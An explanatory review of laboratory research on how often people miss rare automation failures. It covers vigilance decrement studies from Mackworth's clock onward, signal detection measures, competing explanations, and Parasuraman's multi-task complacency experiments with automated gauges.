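# How often people miss rare automation failures: the laboratory evidence

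## What these experiments measure and how a miss is counted

Monitoring automation means watching a machine do a task and stepping in when it makes a mistake. Airline pilots do this with autopilots, and drivers do it with cars that steer themselves within a lane. Most of the time there is nothing to correct. Psychologists have measured how people cope with such work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock-like dial for an occasional double step of its pointer. The observers detected clearly fewer double steps after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace laboratory research on vigilance to Mackworth's work. Vigilance means sustained attention to a display for infrequent, unpredictable signals.

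In experiments on automation, people also watch for rare events over a long period, but the events are now a machine's mistakes. In a typical set-up, a volunteer has several jobs to do at a computer, and software handles one of them, such as correcting gauges that drift out of range. The experimenter programs the software to correct most of the drifts but ignore a few at chosen moments, and the volunteer has to press a key on spotting one of these failures. Because the experimenter knows when each failure began, each response can be checked against a time limit. The detection rate is the share of failures that the volunteer notices within that limit, and the miss rate is the remainder. A volunteer who catches 26 failures out of 40 has a detection rate of 65%.

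### What counts as a failure

In these experiments, an automation failure is an occasion when the automation does not do what it was meant to do, so a person has to notice and act. The term is harder to define outside the laboratory. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, defines it generally as performance below a widely accepted standard or expectation, but points out that somebody has to decide whose expectation counts and whether "the system" includes the people and organisation around the machine. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argue that definitions that are too narrow or too broad weaken models of how people perform.

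The classification summarised in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) separates isolated component faults, bad interplay among automated functions, breakdowns between the automation and its operator, and organisational slips. The ignored gauge is an isolated fault. That simplification is defensible because operators, as van Paassen and colleagues note, regard any loss of the automation's support as a failure, whatever broke underneath. But it also leaves out competing alarms, so a gauge that drifts on an otherwise quiet screen is a much clearer signal than the pilots had in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. There, the instrument faults that set off the aircraft's automatic nose-down trim also produced many other alarms, and the pilots were already busy diagnosing those when the trim problem appeared.

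Failures also divide into misses and false alarms. In an automation miss, the automation does not detect or handle a real event, as when pressure climbs and the alarm stays off. In an automation false alarm, it reports or acts on an event that is not there, as when the alarm sounds at normal pressure. The person can also overlook a failure or report one that never happened, so it matters whether a miss or false alarm is the automation's or the person's.

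A silent failure comes with no warning light, sound or message. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, use the term for cases where a self-steering car drifts without an explicit alert to the driver. They contrast this with a planned handover, where the car detects its own limit and signals the driver to take control. Detection rates for silent failures measure whether people find the problem themselves. When there is an alert, much of what the experimenter measures is how people respond to it.

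### Reliability and failures per hour

Reliability is the share of events that the automation handles correctly. How often the watcher meets a failure also depends on how many events there are. At 95% reliability, a system with 20 events an hour fails once an hour, while a system with 200 events an hour fails ten times. The second system would need 99.5% reliability to fail only once an hour.

Two experiments can therefore report the same reliability and give their volunteers very different monitoring tasks. A signal can also be a small share of events but still appear many times an hour. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, described by Klein and Feltmate, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows with one disk slightly too large, which made up between 2% and 36% of the total. Even 2% is 36 targets an hour, which would be a very high failure rate for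 an autopilot. When the share was higher, observers reported more targets, including more that were not there. The share of signals therefore affects, among other things, how ready people are to report anything at all.

### Signal detection theory

A detection rate alone cannot distinguish skill at spotting failures from readiness to report them. A volunteer who pressed the key every few seconds would catch every failure but be useless as a monitor. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people only on items of one kind and then compute an accuracy score. Experimenters make the same mistake when they count detected failures and ignore false reports.

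Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, separates how well an observer can tell a failing system from a healthy one and how readily the observer reports a failure. It assumes that each look at the display gives the observer an impression of how wrong things seem, and that this impression varies between looks even when the display is the same. Over many looks, impressions of a healthy system form a bell curve around a low value, and impressions of a failing system form an overlapping bell curve around a higher value. The observer picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and reports a failure whenever the impression exceeds it. The hit rate H is the share of the failure curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the healthy curve above it.

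Lowering the cut-off raises both rates and raising it lowers both. Only less overlap between the curves can bring more hits together with fewer false alarms. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell failures from normal running. The usual measure of the criterion is

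c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

which is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. Positive values mean a reluctance to report. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.

Wixted shows why this matters with two imaginary people taking a memory test. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Their accuracy, averaged over both kinds of item, is 84% and 74%, so the first looks clearly better. But d′ is 2.0 for both, and they differ only in how much evidence they need before saying yes.

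Now take an invented watch in which hits fall from 80% in the first half to 60% in the second. What happened to the observer depends on the false alarms:

| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Second half, observer more reluctant to report | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Second half, observer less able to tell | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
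| Second half, observer not attending a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.03 | 0.76 |

If false alarms drop to 2%, d′ barely changes and c more than doubles, which means the observer discriminates nearly as well as before but needs more evidence to report a failure. If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ drops to 1.90, a loss of discrimination. (c also rises in this case, even though the cut-off has not moved relative to the healthy curve, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which are now closer together.) The two cases need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov report that when factory inspectors find fewer faulty items late in a shift, the usual cause is a change in response bias, and that the remedies developed for this would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity.

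The last row of the table shows a problem with explaining misses only by sensitivity and criterion. An observer who looks away, dozes or daydreams for a quarter of the time loses a quarter of the hits and a quarter of the false alarms. The formulas turn this into a moderate loss of sensitivity and a moderate rise in the criterion, although neither has changed. Klein and Feltmate treat such lapses as a separate possible cause of missed signals. They describe one large data set in which the evidence favored a loss of sensitivity until the analysts allowed for lapses, and then favored lapses instead.

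Very low false-alarm rates can also make greater caution look like lost sensitivity. An observer whose true d′ stays at 3.5 might become more cautious in the second half of a test, and make no false alarms in 200 opportunities in either half. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the analyst has to replace the zero, commonly with half an error in 200, or 0.25%. If the hit rate falls from 80% to 60%, the computed d′ falls from 3.65 to 3.06, because the false-alarm rate was already zero and could not fall too. Thomson and colleagues made this argument in 2016 against much of the evidence for sensitivity loss. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think that rejecting sensitivity loss altogether goes too far.

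The vigilance researcher Harry Jerison objected in 1977 that designing tasks to tempt people into more false alarms might remove the features that make a vigilance task a test of sustained attention, since observers in vigilance studies make few false alarms or none. His objection is a strong one for automation experiments, where a display may run continuously and the experimenter has to decide what counts as one opportunity for a false alarm.

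### One failure per person

Some experiments make the automation fail only once for each volunteer, which is closer to life with a reliable machine. Researchers then cannot compute d′ for an individual, because one failure gives a hit rate of either 0 or 1, and z is infinite for both. The standard corrections do not help. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of signals. With n = 1 both become 0.5, so a person who caught the failure and a person who missed it get the same score. Another correction adds 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the signals, which turns every miss into 0.25 and every catch into 0.75, but these values come from the correction and carry almost no information about the person.

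The alternative is to pool results across people. If 12 of 30 volunteers notice the failure, the group's detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 25% to 58%. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling for signal detection measures only when people have comparable sensitivity and bias, which can't be checked if each person sees only one failure. The same result could occur if all 30 had a 40% chance of noticing, or if 12 would always notice and 18 never would, though these two groups would call for quite different training or selection.

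### When a late detection becomes a miss

Most people who overlook a failure at first would find it eventually, so the detection rate depends a good deal on the time limit. Suppose a volunteer meets ten failures and notices nine of them, after 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 14 seconds. The same performance gives a detection rate of 40% with a limit of 5 seconds, 70% with 10 seconds and 90% with 15 seconds.

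Mole and colleagues tested drivers in a simulator where the automated steering began to drift at some point in each 15-second trial, sometimes sharply and sometimes hardly at all. After the researchers removed one participant and the trials in which drivers took over before the drift began (2.5%), drivers took control before the end in 85.6% of trials. The other 14.4% can't all be counted as missed failures, because a trial with a milder drift could end with the car still well inside its lane, before the researchers could see whether the driver would respond.

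Their main measure was how many seconds the driver had left, on taking over, before the car would cross the road edge. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off because it relates the response to the danger. If a drift would reach the edge in 4.7 seconds, a driver who reacts after 3 seconds has 1.7 seconds left. If the drift takes 2.5 seconds, the same reaction comes too late. When a task has no physical deadline, the experimenter has to choose a time limit, and detection rates from studies with different limits are not directly comparable.

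A time limit can also cause late detections to be counted as misses. Response times tend to lengthen during a watch. If a person's typical response time goes from 8 to 11 seconds and the limit is 10 seconds, the measured detection rate drops sharply even though the person still finds most of the failures.

### Vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias

Researchers explain missed failures with three terms whose everyday meanings overlap. The vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer failures, or respond more slowly, the longer they monitor. Complacency is checking an automated system less than is warranted, so that the person misses failures or notices them late. It can be present from the first minute, and according to one account, it happens because people are attending to other tasks. Automation bias is following an automated aid's wrong recommendation, or failing to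 act because the aid gave no alert.

Fifty minutes into an operator's shift, the pressure in a tank passes its limit, the automatic alarm stays off, and the operator does nothing. If the operator would have caught the same failure at minute five, the miss is due to a vigilance decrement. If the operator has checked the gauge only once every ten minutes all shift, when the tank can overfill in two, the cause is complacency. If the operator looked at the gauge, thought it a little high, and took the silent alarm as proof that all was well, the cause is automation bias. More than one of these can apply, since an operator who trusts the alarm has less reason to check the gauge and may check it less as the shift goes on.

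The keypress record is identical in every version. To tell the versions apart, an experimenter has to compare how people respond to the same failure early and late in the watch, how often they looked with how often the task required it, and how they perform with and without the aid.

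## Vigilance experiments with a single display

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared on radar as small blips. The longer a watch lasted, the more blips the radar observers missed. Warm (1993) points out in *Vigilance and Target Detection* that these observers had extensive training and every reason to try hard. According to Noyes, radar operators then worked eight-hour shifts. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, and he set out to find the best shift length.

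### Mackworth's Clock Test

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one step every second, and very occasionally skipped a step. The volunteer's only job was to report these double jumps. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. Both would be right if each half hour had 12 jumps in the first 20 minutes and none in the last ten. In either case, at most 1% of the pointer's movements were signals, but there were still at least 24 signals an hour.

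Volunteers watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hour spells separated by a half-hour break. Detections dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. Warm puts the drop at about 10%, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Klein and Feltmate, in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. Detections fall from near 85% to near 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to a little above 50% in the other two. Observers were thus missing between 15% and nearly a third of the signals at the start, before a decrement had much time to develop.

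The half-hour break fully restored performance. Mackworth also tried other remedies during the two-hour watch. In one version, volunteers watched the clock while listening for a telephone call, and after an hour a single message encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, but performance rose sharply when the message arrived. Another group also watched a second board, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but according to Shalev this had no effect.

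Klein and Feltmate add that feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decrement. They treat the telephone call as an interruption, and report that simply urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. But the call both interrupted people and urged them to do better, so this condition cannot show which of the two helped. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced the fall in detections on a similar clock, which gives some support to the view that interruptions help.

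A volunteer could score well on the clock test without watching the clock. The psychologist Brian Shackel took the test in 1952 as a volunteer in a sleep-deprivation study. His results stayed good through several nights without sleep, and nobody asked him at the time how he had done it. According to Gizmodo, he paced the room counting the clicks and pressed the button when he noticed that the pointer had moved further than his count. The rules allowed 15 seconds for a response, so most of these presses counted as detections.

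### How large the decrement usually is

After Mackworth, many laboratories ran similar experiments with clocks, flashing lights and simulated radar. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, collected 37 of these studies and plotted the percentage of signals detected against time on watch. All 37 used simple visual signals, and the observer knew roughly where a signal would appear but not when.

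Teichner's first plot looked like a random scatter, and sorting the studies by signal rate or signal duration did not help much. When Teichner instead grouped them by how many signals people detected near the start, the curves had a similar shape, and detection fell by an average of 10 percentage points. Half of the drop came in the first 15 minutes and almost all of it within about 35 minutes.

The starting level is the weak point of this analysis. Few of the studies had properly measured detection before the watch began, so Teichner used the highest figure each reported for its first 30 minutes. If the figures vary by chance, this choice makes detection appear to decline even when it has not. Many researchers also averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which causes the opposite error by hiding a rapid fall at the beginning. Teichner accepted that the estimates were "undoubtedly in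 large error" but found no other way to make the studies comparable.

Some studies had much larger losses than average, and about as many had losses of less than 10 points. The largest losses came from tasks in which a clock hand swept around continuously and sometimes paused for a fraction of a second. Teichner left these tasks out of the main curves and attributed their extra losses to tired eyes, because the observer had to follow the hand without a break. Only two usable data sets came from simulated radar, the task that had prompted the research, and neither showed a decrement.

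### What makes the decrement larger or smaller

The easiest way to reduce misses is to make the signal more noticeable. In a 1963 experiment by Baker, which Teichner describes, observers watched a sweeping clock hand for pauses of different lengths. Detections of the shortest pauses fell steeply during the watch, but for pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds the decline was mostly no worse than in other vigilance tasks. Warm reports that lengthening a signal improves detection up to about four seconds. He also reports that when experimenters in one study turned up the volume halfway through a session, observers detected more signals for the rest of it.

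As the number of signals in a session rises, people also detect a larger share of them and respond faster.

How well people detect signals depends on the signal rate they expect as well as the current rate. In experiments published in 1964 and 1967, Colquhoun and Baddeley trained some volunteers with frequent signals and others with rare ones before testing them. Warm reports that those trained with frequent signals did better in the test, whether its signals were frequent or rare. Several other research groups found the same. This affects most of the vigilance literature, because experimenters usually gave a short practice session with far more signals than the real watch would contain. Some of the decrement may therefore come from people adjusting to a lower signal rate than practice had led them to expect.

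Detection also depends on the event rate, which is the number of things per minute that the observer has to inspect, whether or not they are signals. An inspector who sees 30 parts a minute has a higher event rate than one who sees five, even if both see one faulty part an hour. People detect fewer signals at higher event rates, and their performance usually falls more steeply. This effect remains when experimenters keep signals at a constant share of events, so the smaller share of signals in a faster stream can't fully explain it. Observers also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest briefly between events as they can when the timing is regular.

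In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested the combined effect of event rate and having to hold something in memory. Klein and Feltmate describe the two experiments. In the first, volunteers heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some heard bursts of noise and had to report any burst with a tone hidden in it. This is a simultaneous task, because everything needed for the judgement is in the sound. Others heard a series of tones and had to report any that was slightly louder than usual. This is a successive task, because the listener has to compare each tone with a remembered standard. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so they made up the same share of sounds at both rates.

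Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions. Sensitivity, or d′, fell only when the task was successive and the event rate was high. The three tasks in the second experiment were to notice when two flashes of light were both dimmer than usual, when one was dimmer than the other, and when a small circle appeared inside one of them. Hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the first, which required volunteers to compare the flashes with a remembered brightness.

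Parasuraman took this as evidence that the load on memory causes the loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate are not sure, because a slightly louder tone also closely resembles the ordinary tones around it, and the brain may respond less to anything that resembles what it has just heard repeatedly. This habituation would produce the same results without involving memory.

Later evidence complicated this pattern. See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority. The median loss was about half a standard deviation. A high event rate made the loss much larger in successive tasks with simple sensory signals, as Parasuraman's results suggest, but also in simultaneous tasks with letters or numbers. In the other two combinations of task and signal, higher event rates were associated with slightly smaller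 losses. However, many sensitivity scores in this literature come from observers who made very few false alarms, so the pooled figure probably includes some of the artefact described earlier, in which greater caution looks like lost sensitivity.

### Displays with many symbols

In a 1963 experiment by Jerison, monitoring more displays made the decrement worse. Warm reports that observers who watched three displays at once began missing signals from the first one, rather than after the first 5 or 10 minutes.

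Jack Adams and colleagues at the University of Illinois got a quite different result when they simulated an air defense display. Each symbol stood for an aircraft, and the observer had to notice when a letter G beside one changed to an F. The change stayed on the screen for 20 seconds. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) reports that observers caught virtually every signal under all conditions over three-hour sessions. Response times lengthened only slightly. In one experiment, which put either 6 or 36 symbols on the screen, they grew by about one second over three hours with either number.

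Howell, Johnston and Goldstein found a much larger effect in 1966. Their observers watched a grid for symbols that appeared or vanished. With 32 symbols and few signals, the mean response time grew from 8 to 22 seconds, and the longest responses from 24 to 46 seconds. The decrement disappeared when the experimenters more than doubled the number of signals.

*The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) reports a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) experiment with a display modelled on future air traffic control. The researchers assigned 48 male students to watch 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. A radar line swept the screen every six seconds, updating each aircraft's position. Ten times in each half hour, the altitude beside one of the aircraft changed to 999. The students had been told that this meant a malfunction the computer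 had not detected, so the task resembled monitoring automation for silent failures. If they did not respond within a minute, the altitude returned to normal.

The students missed only one signal out of 1,920. Their mean response times were 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16, and only the 16-aircraft group slowed down significantly during the watch. In that group, the shortest responses did not change reliably, but the longest rose from an average of 17 seconds in the first half hour to 23 seconds in the last. Thackray and colleagues took this as a sign of occasional lapses in attention, since a general slowing would have lengthened all the responses.

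| Study | Symbols on the display | Signals per hour | Length of watch | Change during the watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, Stenson and Humes | 6 or 36 | 12 | 3 hours | Mean response about 1 second slower |
| Howell, Johnston and Goldstein | 32 | 36 | 100 minutes | Mean response from 8 to 22 seconds |
| Thackray and colleagues | 4 or 8 | 20 | 2 hours | No significant change |
| Thackray and colleagues | 16 | 20 | 2 hours | Longest responses from 17 to 23 seconds |

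The number of symbols does not explain these differences, since the largest display produced almost no decrement. Memory may explain part of them. An observer has to remember a symbol to notice that it has vanished from a grid, but can see an F among Gs at a glance. However, a 999 is just as visible, and the FAA's students still slowed down with 16 aircraft. Thackray and colleagues could not readily explain the disagreement with Adams.

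The one-minute response limit also contributed to the FAA students' near-perfect detection rate. With a 15-second limit, some of the same responses would have counted as misses.

### Explanations of the decrement

The traditional explanation, underload, is that monitoring gives people too little to do, so their alertness drops and they miss things. This fits the evidence that interruptions and stimulants help. The effect may not be unique to humans. In a 2019 experiment by Melrose and colleagues, people's detections fell from about 80% to 70% over three periods of roughly four minutes, while jumping spiders' fell from about 57% to 40%. A follow-up study found that caffeine reduced the spiders' decline.

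But low alertness does not seem to explain the whole decrement, because added stimulation often does not help. Of the several kinds Adams tested, only asking observers to make a simple decision about each signal reduced the decrement. The FAA study also fits this explanation poorly. Heart rate fell and body movement increased during the watch by similar amounts in all three groups, but only the students with 16 aircraft became slower, and they had the most to look at.

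A newer version of the underload account is mindlessness. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that repetitive tasks lead people to respond by routine and stop paying attention to what they are doing. To encourage this, they reversed the usual instructions and had people press a key for every ordinary event and hold back when a signal appeared. People who described themselves as absent-minded did worse at this task. But in a 1994 study by Grubb and colleagues, absent-minded people did as well as others on a traditional vigilance task, though they rated the work as more mentally demanding.

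The rival view is that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than people can replenish it. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) compared the two explanations in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They asked 64 students to act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, a picture of a part appeared for a fifth of a second. In 5% of the pictures, one dot was too far from the center, which meant the part was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, while the other half pressed it only for good parts, as in Robertson's task.

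The two groups gave almost identical workload ratings, near the top of the scale and far above those from other students who had spent four minutes sorting cards. If the reversed task had made people mindless, the group doing it should have found it less demanding. Both groups of inspectors were also more distressed and less engaged afterwards than the card sorters, and they had more thoughts about how well they were performing than before the watch. Detections fell in both groups, but less in the reversed task, where false alarms were much more common (15.8% against 3.0%).

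These results count against the idea that people find monitoring easy and drift through it. They are weaker evidence that a store of attention ran out. The students rated their workload only once, at the end, so the ratings cannot show that it was highest when they missed signals. A tired or bored person may also find it exhausting to keep watching and give the same high rating. The reversed task also has a scoring problem. Not pressing was the correct response to a damaged part, so a student who stopped responding for a few seconds would get credit for any that went by. Such lapses would raise the false-alarm rate and hide part of the decrement, which is roughly the pattern that Grier and colleagues found. They suggested instead that the false alarms occurred because it is hard to switch between pressing and holding back.

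A third explanation is that people still see the signals but become less willing to report them. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that observers' criterion for reporting a signal became stricter during a watch while their sensitivity (d′) held steady, but the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear fall in d′ in a task with a sweeping clock hand. By 1977 John Swets had reviewed some 30 further applications of signal detection theory and concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decrement and frequently all of it.

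In 1978 Craig proposed that observers adopt a stricter criterion because they begin by expecting too many signals, then cut back their reports to match the true rate as they learn it. Craig's reanalysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this. The effect can be sizeable. Suppose an observer of Mackworth's clock makes 18 reports in the first half hour, 11 right and 7 wrong, and 12 reports in a later half hour, 10 right and 2 wrong. If each half hour has 12 real signals, the detection rate falls from 92% to 83%. Yet d′ is about 4.0 in both half hours, because the false alarms have fallen too.

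This explanation fits the training experiments of Colquhoun and Baddeley well. It fits less well with Mackworth's finding that performance recovered fully after a half-hour break, since people are unlikely to forget how rare the signals are in that time.

The fourth possibility is that people stop paying attention altogether for short periods. Jerison and Pickett argued in 1963 that an observer constantly decides whether looking at the display is worth the effort. If people rarely see a signal when they look, they look less. That would explain why Howell and colleagues could remove the decrement by adding signals, and why the longest response times in the FAA study grew while the shortest did not.

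Hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot separate lapses from the other causes. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani got around this in 2021 by varying signal strength. People generally report stronger signals more often, and plotting how often they report a signal against its strength gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve toward stronger signals. A loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who is not attending will miss even an obvious signal. Klein and Feltmate report that McCarley and Yamani compared curves from early and late in the watch and found credible evidence of all three changes.

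Other work suggests that loss of sensitivity is the least secure of the three. Simulations by McCarley and colleagues, also from 2021, showed that A′, a popular substitute for d′, falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues used the curve-fitting method to reanalyse the large data set mentioned earlier, which came from Luna and colleagues, and attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses. Luna's own analysis had already given reason to doubt the loss, because it appeared only in people whose false-alarm rate was close to zero from the start.

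Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings, and the evidence supports them. Among people who monitor automation, lapses of attention may be the most worrying cause of misses. Many automation failures are obvious to anyone who looks, so a clearer display or a better-informed operator would prevent few of the misses that happen when the operator isn't looking.

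### Are vigilance tasks too artificial?

Critics have argued since about 1960 that the decrement is largely a product of the tasks used to study it. A typical vigilance experiment has one display and a faint signal that disappears after a moment. Operators of real systems usually watch several sources of information, and a warning or a wrong value tends to stay visible until somebody deals with it. Elliott, one of the first critics, wrote in 1960 that close simulations of radar and sonar searches had never produced the rapid early decline seen in laboratories. Adams concluded from the Illinois experiments that the decrement was "probably of little practical consequence for most systems".

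The strongest support for this view is the near-perfect detection in Adams's experiments and in the FAA study. A brief lapse doesn't cause a miss if the signal is still there when the lapse ends. Vigilance researchers have several replies. The first is that operational radar crews were missing submarines before anyone built a laboratory task. Adams describes wartime operators who overlooked targets that should have been obvious, even after engineers had found nothing wrong with the equipment. But the radar signals were faint and brief, so this reply supports the classic experiments as a model of wartime radar more than as a model of later systems.

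A better reply is that when signals last, people notice them late instead of missing them, and a delay can be just as dangerous as a miss. Thackray and colleagues thought that the delays of 24 to 46 seconds in Howell's experiment could matter in real operations if they reflected lapses of attention. Whether such a delay matters depends on how quickly the problem develops, as with the drifting cars described earlier.

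Realism also conflicts with measurement, as Jerison's objection to encouraging false alarms implies. Weaker signals, or confidence ratings after every event, give better estimates of sensitivity but make an experiment less like any real job. Klein and Feltmate accept that each study must give up some realism or some control, and recommend that the field use a variety of methods so that studies have different weaknesses.

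Even in the more realistic experiments described here, signals were far more frequent than failures are in most automated systems. The students in the FAA's experiment saw three malfunctions in a three-minute practice session and then one about every three minutes for two hours. They also had nothing else to do, whereas an air traffic controller or a pilot usually has other work that competes with monitoring.

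## Multi-task experiments with repeated automation failures

In the early 1990s, Parasuraman and colleagues at the Catholic University of America had people monitor automation while doing manual work, and made the automation fail many times in each session.

Parasuraman's team added the manual work because an earlier single-task study had found little sign of complacency. In that study, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people do an air traffic task with an automated aid that failed twice. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, explains that Parasuraman's team attributed the result to the short sessions and the lack of other tasks. NASA's aviation incident reports suggested that complacency was most likely when a pilot had many jobs to do.

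### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Comstock and Arnegard developed the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at NASA for research on workload. The program runs several simplified flying tasks side by side on one screen. People who have never flown can do them, so researchers don't need pilots. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes about 30 years of revisions by NASA, the US Air Force, universities and the Army, which left the basic tasks largely unchanged. NASA's original could not automate the gauges. Parasuraman's team left out the radio task and changed the software so that it could automate any of the other three tasks.

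In the tracking task, a circle drifts around a window and the person uses a joystick to hold it in the center. In the fuel task, the person switches pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level, and a pump occasionally stops working. In the monitoring task, the person watches four gauges that show temperature and pressure. The pointers move constantly but normally stay within a fixed distance of the middle. In a malfunction, one pointer shifts and fluctuates around a new position.

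When the automation detected a fault, a red light came on above the gauges and the software corrected the fault in four seconds, during which the response keys did not work. The automation failed only by missing faults, and the green "OK" light stayed on when it did. The person then had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press the key for that gauge. After a correct press, the pointer immediately returned to the middle and stood still for 1.5 seconds. Without a correct press, the software reset the gauge at the end of the ten seconds and the failure counted as missed. People who overlooked a failure therefore had little reason to suspect it.

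### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. An earlier report to the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes a 24-person experiment with the same tasks, reliability levels and four 30-minute sessions. This is very probably the first experiment in the 1993 paper, which would leave 16 people for the second.

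The 24 volunteers, aged 19 to 43, first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The researchers then told them that software would handle the gauges and that they should concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks. The researchers also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that the volunteers had to catch any malfunction it missed.

Each session had three ten-minute blocks, with 16 malfunctions in each block. For some volunteers, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at 87.5% for half of them and 56.25% for the other half. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. To imitate a total failure, the researchers shut the automation off for everyone in the last two of the twelve blocks.

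| Condition | Reliability | Failures per 10-minute block | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 2 | 12 |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 7 | 42 |
| Variable | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | 27 on average |
| Automation off (last two blocks) | None | 16 | 96 |

People detected over 75% of the malfunctions under manual control, but only about 32% of the automation's failures when it was on. Parasuraman's team reported these averages in a paper in Morrison's progress report, *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993). The 32% must describe the constant-reliability groups, because the variable-reliability group detected over 80% of the failures after the fourth block.

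The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group did better in each of the eleven blocks that followed. When the automation shut down, the constant groups improved but still did worse than the variable group, although everyone now had the same 16 malfunctions to find in each block.

A detection rate of 32% over the ten automated blocks means catching about 6 of 20 failures at the higher reliability, or about 22 of 70 at the lower one. At the lower reliability, the automation corrected 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each block and the person would have caught about 2 more, for a total of about 11. People working without automation found at least 12.

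Other groups of volunteers performed similarly. In a later experiment that Parasuraman's team described in Morrison's report, 18 people without flying experience detected about 35% of failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. Eight experienced pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% with automation. Twelve nonpilots did worse overall but showed a similar drop. Prinzel describes a 1997 replication in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the center of the screen. People still monitored poorly when reliability was constant, so the position of the gauges does not explain the misses.

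### Premature cognitive commitment

Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that people form when they first meet something and don't reconsider as long as they keep meeting it in the same way. Langer thought that routine, repetition and very high or low workload encouraged it. The team reasoned that if the automation's reliability stayed constant, people would decide early how good it was and then stop checking, but if its reliability kept changing, they would keep an open mind. They therefore expected the two groups to monitor equally well at first and gradually diverge.

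The results fit this prediction, and the researchers could rule out several other explanations. The groups had found malfunctions equally well by hand. They responded equally fast to the failures they did detect, so the variable group was not trading speed for accuracy. Their tracking and fuel scores did not differ significantly, which suggests the variable group had not neglected those tasks to watch the gauges.

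When the automation's reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. People whose automation missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did about as poorly as people whose automation missed 2, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. The variable group's advantage therefore can't come from a higher signal rate. If frequent failures had simply taught people to expect more of them, as frequent signals did in Colquhoun and Baddeley's training experiments, the group with constant low reliability should have done best.

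This result is also hard to explain with the usual idea of complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because they trust it. People have little reason to trust automation that misses nearly half of all malfunctions. Langer's idea doesn't require trust, because a person can settle on a poor opinion of a machine as well as a good one, but it is unclear why a poor opinion would lead anyone to check less. The researchers inferred the mindset from the detection rates and did not measure it separately. A simpler possibility is that any noticeable change keeps people alert. For the variable group, the red light came on 14 times in one block and 9 times in the next, while for the others the number never changed.

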